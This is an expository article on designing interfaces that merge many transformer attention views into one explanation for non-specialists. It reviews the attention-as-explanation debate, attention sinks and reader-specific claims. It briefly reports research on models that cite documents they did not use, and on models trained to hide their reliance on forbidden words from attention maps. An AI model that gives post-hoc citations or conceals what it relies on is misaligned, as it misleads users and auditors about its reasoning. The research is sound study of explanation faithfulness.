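# Designing interfaces that merge many attention views into one explanation

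## What attention views show and why there are so many

A transformer is a neural network that processes text or images as a sequence of small units and passes information between them many times, through an operation called attention, before producing an output. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the architecture for machine translation, and the architecture now underlies the language models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Attention also produces tables of numbers that record how much each unit took from each of the others. Vaswani and colleagues printed some of these tables as pictures and suggested that they could make models easier to interpret. An attention view is any display of such numbers, whether for one unit or for a larger part of the model.

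Specialists can browse attention views one by one, but users without training in machine learning need a single picture and a sentence that explains it, so a designer has to merge the views.

### Tokens, layers and heads

A verb that follows "the key to the cabinets" must agree with "key", so "is" fits and "are" does not, even though the plural "cabinets" comes right before the verb. Bock and Miller found in 1991 that speakers who continue this phrase often say "are", as Timkey and Linzen (2023) recount in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*. Researchers now run transformers on the same kind of sentence. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026), for example, uses "The key to the cabinets were rusty".

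The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. In an image model, a token is a patch of the picture. Common words mostly stay whole, so the phrase probably yields five tokens. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "empowers", which is split into "em" and "powers". If a model cut "cabinets" into "cabinet" and "s", the plural ending would get its own shading on the screen.

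Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vectors pass through the transformer's layers in sequence. Within each layer, several attention heads move information between positions in parallel, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a text-generating model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. In the example, the final token is "cabinets", so any information about "key" that the model uses to predict the next token must reach that position.

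A residual connection carries each token's vector past the attention heads and adds their output to it. Another does the same around the feed-forward network. Vaswani and colleagues write the result as LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)), where x is the incoming vector, Sublayer(x) is the output of the heads or the network, and LayerNorm rescales the sum. Attention tables don't show this path, which can preserve the plural content of the vector at "cabinets" from layer to layer even if every head at that position takes its information from "key".

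Text-generating models also apply a causal mask, which blocks information from later tokens. For example, "key" can't receive information from "cabinets", because "cabinets" comes after it. BERT, a Google model used for tasks such as classifying text, has no such mask, so each token can receive information from tokens on both sides. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, present this as the model's main difference from OpenAI's GPT.

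### How a head computes its weights

A head is one attention unit in a layer, with its own pattern of which tokens read from which. "Read" is shorthand for some multiplication and addition. The head computes three shorter vectors from each token's current vector: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what information would be useful at a position, the key encodes what information the position contains, and the value is the content passed between positions. The key vector is unrelated to the word "key" in the example.

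To find out how much one token reads from another, the head multiplies the reader's query with the other token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. It divides this score by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns any set of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. With all queries stacked as the rows of a matrix Q and all keys as the rows of K, the whole computation is

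A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Each entry of A is an attention weight, the share of a head's attention at one token that goes to another, from 0 to 1. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the size of the vectors. If the entries of the two vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so vectors with more entries tend to give larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push softmax into a region with almost no gradient for training. Their heads used d = 64, so they divided the scores by 8.

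Here is a small attention matrix for the example, with invented numbers. Each row shows how much one token attends to each of the tokens in the columns.

| | the | key | to | the | cabinets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the** | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **key** | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **to** | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| **the** | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| **cabinets** | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

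The bottom row comes from scaled scores of 1, 2, 0, 0 and 1. The weight for "key" is e² divided by the sum of the exponentials across the row, which is 7.39 / 14.83, or 0.50. The zeros in the upper right come from the causal mask, which sets those scores to minus infinity before the softmax.

Each row adds up to 1 but the columns do not, so a column total is a poor measure of importance. The column for the opening "the" totals 2.23 and the column for "key" only 1.75, even though "key" has the larger weight in three of the four rows where both are available. The opening word's lead comes from the first row, where the mask lets it attend only to itself, with a weight of 1.

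### The weight is one of two factors

An attention weight fixes the share that a token contributes. How much content that share holds depends on the value vector, as Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, showed by rewriting the output of a head at token i as a weighted sum:

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j, and f(xⱼ) is the vector of token j after the head's value and output transformations. A token with a high weight and a very short f(x) adds almost nothing. Suppose that in the bottom row above, f(x) has length 1 for "key" and length 4 for "cabinets". "Key" then adds a vector of length 0.50 × 1 = 0.50, while "cabinets" adds one of length 0.18 × 4 = 0.72. A heat map of the weights would shade "key" almost three times as strongly as "cabinets", even though "cabinets" adds the longer vector.

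Kobayashi and colleagues measured the lengths of the vectors that attention weights multiply, using BERT-base and 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a typical head, the lengths varied by about 22% around their mean, so for many tokens the weight is a reasonable guide to the contribution. In the most uneven head, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The mismatch between weight and contribution was worst for the marker that BERT uses to separate passages. It received very large weights but contributed little, because its vectors were short where its weights were high (a rank correlation of −0.69). An interface that colours tokens by BERT's raw weights will therefore tend to highlight this marker.

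Multiplying the weight by the length of the vector only partly fixes this. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel in the sum, and a large contribution to one head's output may still leave the model's answer unchanged. Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether attention explains a model's output at all.

### Counting the views

For each input, every head in every layer computes its own attention matrix, so the number of matrices is the number of layers times the number of heads per layer. Devlin and colleagues report 12 layers of 12 heads for BERT-base and 24 layers of 16 heads for BERT-Large. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) gives counts for 2025 models, taken from the official configuration files.

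Many recent models complicate the count because several query heads share one set of keys and values. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, has 32 query heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values. The software still returns a separate attention pattern for each query head, so the query heads are the ones to count (*Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift*, 2026).

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Matrices per input | Source |
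|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | 12 | 144 | Devlin and colleagues |
| BERT-Large | 24 | 16 | 384 | Devlin and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 32 | 512 | *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift* |
| Mistral-Small-24B (2025) | 40 | 32 | 1,280 | *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* |
| OLMo-2-32B (2025) | 64 | 40 | 2,560 | *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* |

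The number of weights in the matrices grows with the square of the text's length. *DODRIO* (Wang, Turko and Chau, 2021) gives the total for BERT-base as 144 × tokens × tokens, which is 3,600 weights for the five-token phrase and about 2.4 million for a 128-token passage. In OLMo-2-32B, a 1,000-token prompt produces roughly 1.3 billion weights after the causal mask removes almost half. A 200-token answer then adds 200 rows to every matrix.

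A designer could cut this down by keeping only the row used to predict the word in question. For the verb after "the key to the cabinets", that leaves 2,560 rows of five numbers in OLMo-2-32B. These rows can be hard to interpret because information often moves through the model in stages. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, traced subject-verb agreement through a language model and found that information from the subject moved to the words between the subject and the verb in the middle layers. A high weight on "to" in a late layer may therefore mean that the head is copying information that came from "key" in an earlier layer. The column is labeled with the word at that position, but after a few layers the vector there also contains information from other words. Attention rollout tries to follow such paths by multiplying the attention matrices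 of successive layers.

### Patterns that conflict

Attention heads have different patterns, so showing only one would not represent the rest. In *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, the paper that presents the viewer BertViz, Vig (2019) describes one GPT-2 head in which each word attends to the word before it, and another that spreads its attention about evenly over the preceding words. Other heads link subjects with their verbs.

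The heads that matter for an answer may not have the most legible patterns. Ferrando and Costa-jussà identified a head in layer 13 that writes the subject's number, singular or plural, into the vector from which the model predicts the verb. That head spreads its attention across the whole context. A head in layer 17 would give a clearer view because it attends mainly to the subject noun, as grammar would suggest.

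Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, found something similar on a larger scale. They ran models from five families on pairs of prompts that differed only in the subject pronoun, copied one head's output from one run into the other, and measured how far the predicted verb form shifted. In languages that conjugate their verbs, the 20 heads with the strongest effect sent on average 0.29 of their attention to the pronoun and 0.69 to tokens other than the pronoun and the infinitive. A share of 0.29 is large for a single word, but most of these heads' attention still went elsewhere. The prompts were fill-in conjugation exercises, so ordinary sentences may give different figures.

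Many heads have little bearing on a given question. In *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, Africa (2025) searched the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small for a subset that could handle subject-verb agreement alone. For the simplest prompts, such as "Alice" followed by a verb, 12 heads reached an accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.70 for the full model. For prompts that combined several complications, the search kept 125 heads, which reached 0.80, compared with 1.00 for the full model. The study is small, its search procedure is crude, and Africa distrusts some of the results, but it suggests that an interface with a fixed list of important heads may fail when the sentence changes.

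The problem remains even in models with few heads. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a test on a toy model with two layers and one head per layer. In three training runs, blocking the link from subject to verb in the second layer cut accuracy to about 0.50. In a fourth run, part of the information went through the first layer, so blocking that link alone was not enough. Although the design was the same in all four runs, the second layer's attention matrix would have shown only part of the route in the fourth.

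### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model's output depended on, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for this distinction because researchers kept conflating the two.

They illustrate it with an imaginary system that explains its answers by highlighting words. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve. But the highlights would bear no relation to how the model reached its answers, so anyone who took them for the reasons behind those answers would be mistaken.

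The example phrase can mislead in the same way. If a screen shades "key" after the model has written "is", the shading looks like proof that the model found the subject to anyone who knows English grammar. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, broke the internal vectors of a small model, Pythia-70M, into features, components that each tend to carry one meaning. They then removed or inserted the features for grammatical number. When they removed the plural features from a plural subject, the model produced a singular verb. The singular features had a weaker effect, so they concluded that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default. Two larger models gave similar results. If that holds for the phrase about the cabinets, the model may write "is" largely because no plural signal from the subject reached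 the verb. The shading on "key" would then be plausible but at best half right as an account of the cause. This is an inference from their result, since they did not set out to test attention displays, but a heat map alone could not rule it out.

### One screen, one conclusion

The designer must reduce hundreds or thousands of attention patterns, which may conflict, to one picture and one conclusion. Designers usually do this with a merged score, which combines many heads and layers into a single number for each token or passage. Suppose one head at "cabinets" gives 0.80 to "key" and 0.10 to "cabinets", and another head gives 0.10 and 0.80. Their average is 0.45 for each word. The screen would show two equally shaded words, a pattern that occurs in neither head, and a reader would conclude that the model favored neither noun. That conclusion is false if the head that reads from "cabinets"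 has no influence on the verb.

Vaswani and colleagues gave transformers several heads because averaging within a single head stops it from picking up different kinds of information at different positions. Merging the heads into one score brings the averaging back, so the designer needs some basis other than the attention weights for deciding which heads to count and how heavily.

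## Choosing the reader and the question

Which heads to count depends on who will read the explanation and what question it should answer, so the designer should settle both before drawing any view. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, reviewed the debate over attention as explanation and found that papers often didn't state the intended user. Most of the papers tried to identify which input words mattered most for a prediction, and they seemed to be written for model developers. A developer can treat a misleading heat map as a lead and run another test, but a clinician, or someone checking a summary against its source, will probably take it as the finding.

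### Three questions behind one heat map

Suppose a screen shades "key" after the model has continued "the key to the cabinets" with "is". A reader could take the shading to mean any of three things, each of which needs different data to support it: that the model attended to "key", that the choice of "is" depended on "key", or that the model generally identifies the subject of a sentence before it produces a verb.

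Attention weights can show which positions the model attended to, but only within a particular head. For the example matrix in the previous section, a correct conclusion would be: "In this head, 'cabinets' gives half of its attention to the position of 'key'." The conclusion refers to the position because the vector there may no longer describe "key" alone, and it includes no claim about the verb. Bastings and Filippova consider the role of attention a legitimate research subject, but point out that a weight describes one point in the computation, while a word's importance depends on the whole path from input to output.

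To find out what an answer depended on, someone has to change the input and measure what happens to the output. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this for models that answer from documents. They remove part of the context C, have the model score the same response R to the same query Q again, and compare the two probabilities:

drop = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without the part, Q)

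A large drop means the model would have been much less likely to write this response without that part. In the cabinets example, a correct conclusion would be "With 'keys' in place of 'key', the probability of 'is' falls from 0.90 to 0.15." (The numbers in this and the other sample conclusions below are invented.) Replacing the word works better than deleting it here, because "the to the cabinets" is not English. Bastings and Filippova warn that a damaged input may change the output simply because it is unlike the training data.

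A claim about how the model works in general needs evidence from many inputs. An example is "Across 1,000 sentences with a second noun between subject and verb, switching off this head changed the verb in 410." The conclusion should include the type of sentence because the result may not hold for other types, as Africa's study of GPT-2 Small suggested.

Users rarely seem to ask where a model looked. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) sorts users' questions into nine categories, such as why the system made a prediction, what would change it, how the system works overall and how well it performs, but none is about where the model looked. The categories came from interviews with 20 designers of AI products, mostly about predictive systems, so chatbot users may have other questions. Still, a reader who wants to know why a model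 gave an answer will probably take an attention map as the reason.

### Finding out who the reader is

"Non-specialist" is too broad a description to design for. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue against sorting readers into experts and novices, or by job title. They distinguish three kinds of knowledge, which are formal (from education), instrumental (from using tools) and personal (from experience). They also ask what the reader knows about machine learning, the subject of the data and the wider setting. A cardiologist may have all three kinds of knowledge about heart disease and none about transformers.

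Suresh and colleagues also separate what a reader needs from what the reader knows. An auditor with little training in machine learning may still want the case-by-case detail that other frameworks reserve for developers.

The easiest way to find out what readers want to know is to ask them. Liao and colleagues did this with nine doctors and research nurses, for a system that would predict events such as unplanned hospital admissions. They first discussed the task, then asked what participants would want to understand about the system, why, and what a good answer would look like. Participants came up with 54 questions, between 3 and 12 each. The one who asked 12 had long experience with AI, so a designer who interviews only such people will get an unrepresentative list.

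It also helps to ask people again once they have something to use. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) tested the question bank behind the nine categories and found that participants working with an AI system repeatedly raised needs that the bank didn't cover.

### Four readers and their target sentences

A target sentence is a correct statement the reader should be able to make after using the screen. Writing it before designing the screen shows which data to include.

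A person checking an answer against a document needs to establish whether a passage supports the answer and whether the model used that passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the first corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution. The reader can check support by reading the passage. Attention weights have no bearing on support, because it doesn't depend on the model. As *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) points out, the same passage would support the same sentence if another model had written it.

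It is harder to check whether a model used a source, and a citation is weak evidence that it did. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes models that answer from memory and then cite a document that agrees. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer questions from five passages and cite one after each sentence. They then copied four words of the answer into a passage that the model had not cited for that sentence, and ran the model again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

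The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of sentences on three Wikipedia-based datasets, and for 3% on a set of web pages. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia-based questions. That may not be the rate in normal use, since the test measures how easily planted words attract a citation. It does show that this reader needs a separate test of use:

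> "The model relied on passage 2 for this sentence. Without passage 2, the probability of the sentence falls from 0.60 to 0.05. I still have to check whether passage 2 supports the sentence."

**A clinician using a classifier** may ask "Why this risk?", as one of Liao and colleagues' participants did. She wanted reasons that she could address in the patient's care. But the question can mean why the classifier gave a high score or why the patient is in danger, and changing the input only answers the former. A phrase about earlier admissions can raise the score without pointing to anything a doctor could treat. The target sentence should therefore be about the score:

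> "The risk score is 0.81 and falls to 0.46 without the phrase 'two admissions since March'. I can't tell from this what is causing the patient's condition."

The sentence also has to be short. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, 16 of 20 participants insisted on a simple interface that fits into their existing records system, while 9 of 20 said an explained rationale would make them more confident. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study on reading electrocardiograms, most clinicians did not particularly want to know how an algorithm reached its decision if it was highly accurate. Greater confidence is a poor goal by itself. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes a "white box paradox", in which persuasive explanations of wrong advice create unwarranted trust.

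In the United States, the explanation can affect whether the FDA regulates a product as a medical device. The agency's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives nonbinding guidance on which software it regulates this way. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), one criterion for staying outside that regulation is that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation. An analysis in the National Law Review reports that the agency will also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is. An attention map alone would be a weak basis for such a review, because it doesn't establish which findings the recommendation depended on.

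**A learner** can reasonably ask where a head looked, because attention is the thing being studied. The main risk is that one example will look like a rule, so the sentence should include its own limit:

> "In this sentence, this head gives most of its attention to the previous word. I would have to try other sentences to know whether it usually does."

**An auditor** needs a result over many cases. Suresh and colleagues list detecting discriminatory behavior among the tasks that serve compliance, along with measuring how particular factors influence the output, since regulations may restrict the use of some of them. For a model that screens loan applications, the target sentence could be:

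> "In 64 of 2,000 applications, changing only the postcode changed the decision."

A single such case shows that the postcode can affect a decision. The postcode could have an effect even if an attention map leaves it unshaded. Bastings and Filippova cite work by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to give forbidden words little attention while still relying on them.

### What experts and non-specialists need

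Most attention displays come from work with experts, who want something different from all four of these readers. Before building a tool that shows every head of a model at once, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AttentionViz*, interviewed five machine learning researchers. All five wanted to understand how attention informs a model's behavior. They also wanted to compare heads, partly to find ones they could remove, and to spot anomalies that might help with debugging. Yeh and colleagues turned these goals into four design tasks:

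- show the heads of all layers together
- let users explore how queries and keys interact
- let users move between a single sentence or image, a head and the whole model
- support other models and datasets

These tasks suit people who look for hypotheses and test them elsewhere, and none of the tasks is meant to deliver a conclusion. Even so, some experts had doubts when they saw the finished tool. One worried that showing all the heads might be overwhelming and asked for a way to summarize them. Another asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" when looking at plots that reduce many dimensions to two or three.

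Before designing the *PatchLens* interface, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) ran a workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students, none of whom had a background in machine learning research. The students used logit lens, a technique that translates a model's internal state at each layer into the words closest to it. Ten of the 13 rated themselves "not at all" or "slightly" familiar with heat maps, the usual format for these results, and several asked for a more direct, token-by-token display.

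Of the ten students who completed the exercise, nine found signs of potentially interesting behavior with their own prompts. One student's prompt paired "man" with "woman", "king" with "queen" and "actor" with "actress", then left the model to complete the pair for "pilot". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly before the last layer predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The observation was sound for that one prompt, but the student did not know how to "draw firm conclusions about general trends in model behavior". Another student produced too many graphs to read.

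This was a small workshop in a single discipline, and it did not test attention views. Attention views would probably cause more trouble, since their cells contain weights where logit lens at least shows words. From the workshop, earlier research and the techniques themselves, Lincroft and colleagues derived five design challenges:

1. A model's internal states have no readable form, and the usual charts assume practice that non-specialists lack.
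2. Running a technique is only one part of an experiment. The user also has to turn a question into suitable prompts, interpret the result and decide what to try next.
3. An informative result can look like a fault. If changing an internal state leaves the answer as it was, a researcher learns something, but a learner may think that the tool is broken.
4. Results don't show their own limits. Changing one state in one pair of prompts supports a claim about that state in that pair, and nothing in the output marks the boundary.
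5. The model on the screen differs from the chatbots people know. Students were confused that it predicts a next token at every position, because a chatbot shows only the finished reply.

### The written specification

The designer can deal with null results and limits in advance by writing down what the interface may claim and when it must decline to conclude. Here is a specification for the person checking an answer against documents:

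| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Reader | Knows the subject of the documents, has no training in machine learning, and can open every passage |
| Question | Which passages did this sentence of the answer depend on? |
| Permitted claim | "The model relied on passage N for this sentence", if removing passage N at least halves the sentence's probability |
| Decline to conclude | If removing passages, alone or in groups, never halves the probability |

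The threshold comes from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who count a source as relevant if removing it changes the probability of the response by a factor of at least 2. They used it to count sources in an experiment, so a designer should check that it suits the product. Testing groups of sources matters because two passages may state the same fact, and removing only one of them could leave the probability almost unchanged.

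When the interface has no passage to show, it could display the message "This test found no passage that the sentence depended on. The model may have written it from memory." An attention map can't show this, because each row of weights adds up to 1 whether or not the documents mattered, so some token will always have the darkest shade.

The other readers need different stopping conditions. The clinician's screen should not single out a phrase if removing any of several phrases lowers the score by about the same small amount. The learner's screen should not make a general claim about a head from one sentence, and the auditor's should not give an overall rate if the sample leaves out a group that the rule protects. If the team can't run ablations, the screen should report only where particular heads attended, not a reason for the answer.

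## What attention weights can and cannot prove

Since 2019, researchers have disputed whether attention weights can show why a model gave an answer. The first experiments used small classifiers that predate today's language models, but the arguments still apply to any interface that presents an attention heat map as the reason for a model's answer.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector hₜ per word. A single attention layer gave each vector a weight αₜ, and the classifier predicted from the weighted sum Σαₜhₜ. They trained these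 models on movie reviews, news articles, hospital discharge summaries and several other kinds of text.

Researchers compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The first was how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word, and the second was the gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction reacts to a tiny change in the word. For movie reviews, the rank correlation with attention was about 0.30 for deletion and 0.37 for gradients, where 1 means identical rankings. For newsgroup posts, the correlation was between 0.05 and 0.14.

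They then kept the trained model fixed and searched for other weights α̃ that would leave its prediction ŷ almost unchanged. For a single alternative, the search was:

maximize JSD(α̃, α) subject to TVD(ŷ(α̃), ŷ(α)) ≤ 0.01

JSD (Jensen-Shannon divergence) measures how far apart two sets of weights are, from 0 for identical sets to about 0.69 for sets that don't overlap. TVD (total variation distance) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the output probabilities, so the limit on TVD allows a yes-or-no prediction to shift by one percentage point. For many texts, the search found weights whose JSD from the model's own weights was close to the maximum. In one negative movie review, the model's own weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but both gave a strongly negative output of 0.01. Someone who saw only the second heat map would get a different and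 rather strange explanation.

The exception was discharge summaries of patients with diabetes, where changing the attention weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words reveal the diagnosis.

Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network caused the trouble, because it spreads information from each word across all the vectors. In the extreme case, where every hₜ is the same vector h, the weighted sum is hΣαₜ = h for any weights, since they add up to 1.

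### Removing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer, whatever words those vectors now represent. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and ran the classifier again. Their models classified questions by topic or predicted review ratings, and in the main version the final attention layer weighted whole sentences.

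In 8% to 12% of documents, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the decision while removing a random sentence did not. The reverse was much rarer, so the weights carry some information. But in 84% to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the decision. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences may each be enough for the decision. If so, a heat map with one dark sentence exaggerates how much the decision depends on that sentence.

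Another test removed items from the top of a ranking downwards until the model's decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In every model whose vectors contained context from neighboring words, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse.

The amount of context made a large difference. Serrano and Smith compared the recurrent network with one that mixes in only a few neighboring words and one that mixes in none. With less mixing, the decision changed after far fewer removals, and with no mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's suspicion, and so does their own finding that the correlation between attention and gradients for movie reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 when they replaced the recurrent network with a simple model that processes each word separately.

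### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each text, even though a trained part of the model computes them. Nobody had shown that a complete model would produce the alternative weights. They also argued that attention offers *an* explanation, and that finding another doesn't make it false. The average movie review in the data has 179 tokens, so many different sets of weights can produce the same score.

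They first checked whether the models needed attention. Giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. They dropped both news datasets because changing weights that hardly matter can't settle the dispute. On the diabetes summaries, equal weights lowered the score more, from 0.775 to 0.706.

They then trained a complete second model, a, to imitate the predictions of the original, b, while using different weights. Training minimized

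TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where KL is another measure of the distance between two sets of weights and λ sets how hard training pushes them apart. On movie reviews, one such model scored 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original, at an average JSD of 0.615. Very different weights can therefore come from a complete, working model.

The imitator's attention weights were less useful in a different model, though. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a simple classifier that sees each word without context and made it use preset attention weights. On movie reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitator's. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter for judging a review. But the test measures how much the weights help a different model, so it doesn't show that the original model's decision depended on those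 words.

Later papers narrowed the dispute but did not settle it. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that nobody can tell whether very different weights are a trick or a valid alternative without knowing which explanations are plausible for the dataset. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the imitation method failed to produce alternative weights for either question answering or judging whether one sentence follows from another. Alternatives seem easier to find for some tasks than for others.

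The two sides nearly agree on the point that matters most for an interface. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their results are a reason for caution for anyone who wants one faithful account of a prediction. A screen with a single heat map and a single conclusion line presents itself as that one account, so the defense of attention as one explanation among several doesn't justify the design.

### Do the results apply to transformers?

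The models tested in the three 2019 papers had one attention layer, or two in Serrano and Smith's case, followed directly by a classifier. A transformer has hundreds of attention heads, plus residual connections and feed-forward networks that can carry information around any one of them. Its attention weights are therefore less directly connected to its answer, so the critics' doubts probably apply more strongly. But none of the three papers tested a transformer, and Serrano and Smith list multi-head attention among the things that might behave differently.

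In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head of four text-generating models (GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two Llama 3.2 models) to test whether the models would make better use of earlier text. GPT-2 and the smaller Llama model showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved at short distances but got worse at long ones. The larger Llama model got worse, although that result rests on two runs.

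Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention largely describes a computation without driving it, but their experiment is too weak to support a conclusion that strong. The average weight on the chosen tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in the smaller Llama model, but this was only an increase from about 0.011 to 0.013 or 0.014. They verified the increase at a distance of five tokens, but not at the longer distances where they looked for effects.

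The study's second line of evidence doesn't support its claim that the fall in attention with distance fails to predict how well a model retrieves facts. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above three wrong ones in 84.0% of trials, against 58.5% for the smaller Llama model. But OPT-1.3B also kept more of its attention at that distance, so this result is what one would expect if attention did matter. The study does support a narrower warning that an average over all heads and layers can change without a matching change in what the model does.

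A low correlation between attention and gradients, one of the original arguments against attention, does not prove that attention is at fault, because methods for scoring the importance of inputs can disagree with each other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey, cites a comparison of six such methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Every such method depends on assumptions, such as what it means for a word to be absent. However, Jain and Wallace found that gradients and word deletion agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention on almost all their datasets.

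Three features of transformers can make an accurate display of attention weights misleading: the size of the vectors the weights multiply, attention sinks, and the mixing of information between positions.

### High weights on short vectors

In the cabinets example, "key" had the larger weight but "cabinets" contributed more, because its vector was longer. The gap can be much wider than it was there. Suppose token A has a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.1, while token B has a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2.0:

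A: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06
B: 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.40

B has a third of A's weight but contributes more than six times as much, so a token with a low weight can still make a large contribution. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the example of a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20. The product is 2.0, twice the contribution of a vector of length 1 that receives all the attention.

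Kobayashi and colleagues found that rarer words in BERT had longer vectors on average (rank correlation 0.75), while average attention weights were almost unrelated to word frequency (0.06). BERT thus seems to reduce the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors, which a heat map of the weights doesn't show. A reader may see "the" shaded as strongly as "diabetes" and wonder why the model attended to it so much.

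Some merging methods therefore start from the product of weight and length.

### Attention sinks

Each row of weights adds up to 1, so a head must assign its attention to some token even when none is useful to it. In many models, most of that attention then goes to a token that contributes little, which researchers call an attention sink.

The attention sink is usually the first token, the only one that every position can attend to under a causal mask. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the first token can attend only to itself, so attention never adds information from other tokens to it. The paper also suggests that sinks may be useful because they slow the process by which repeated mixing makes all the tokens' vectors alike.

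Models produce attention sinks in different ways. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink to three interacting parts: a learned bias in the queries, the first feed-forward network's treatment of position, and the structure of the keys. Disrupting any of them weakened, removed or moved the sink. Other models lack at least one of these parts but still have sinks, so a fix for GPT-2 may not work for them.

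Sinks can take a large share of attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that Qiu and colleagues measured 46.7% of attention on the first token in a 15-billion-parameter model. The share also differs between heads. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, *Surgery* (2026) found a strong sink in the first head of layer 32 and a weak one in the first head of layer 1.

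Dangal and Shakya's data show how an attention sink at the start of the text can distort an average. In the smaller Llama model, mean attention at a distance of 95 tokens was 87% lower than at 5 tokens. At 100 tokens, it was 3.7 times as high as at 5, because some of the sampled positions at that distance coincided with the start of the text. They left that distance out of the analysis. A merged view without such a check could lead a reader to think that the opening of a text is especially important to the model.

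Some recent designs reduce sinks. Qiu and colleagues added a gate, a learned factor that can shrink a head's output depending on the input. A head can then contribute little without needing a sink. The first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8% with a separate gate for each head, but only to 30.1% with one gate value shared by all heads. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) surveys other approaches, including changes to softmax, learned biases and different pre-training.

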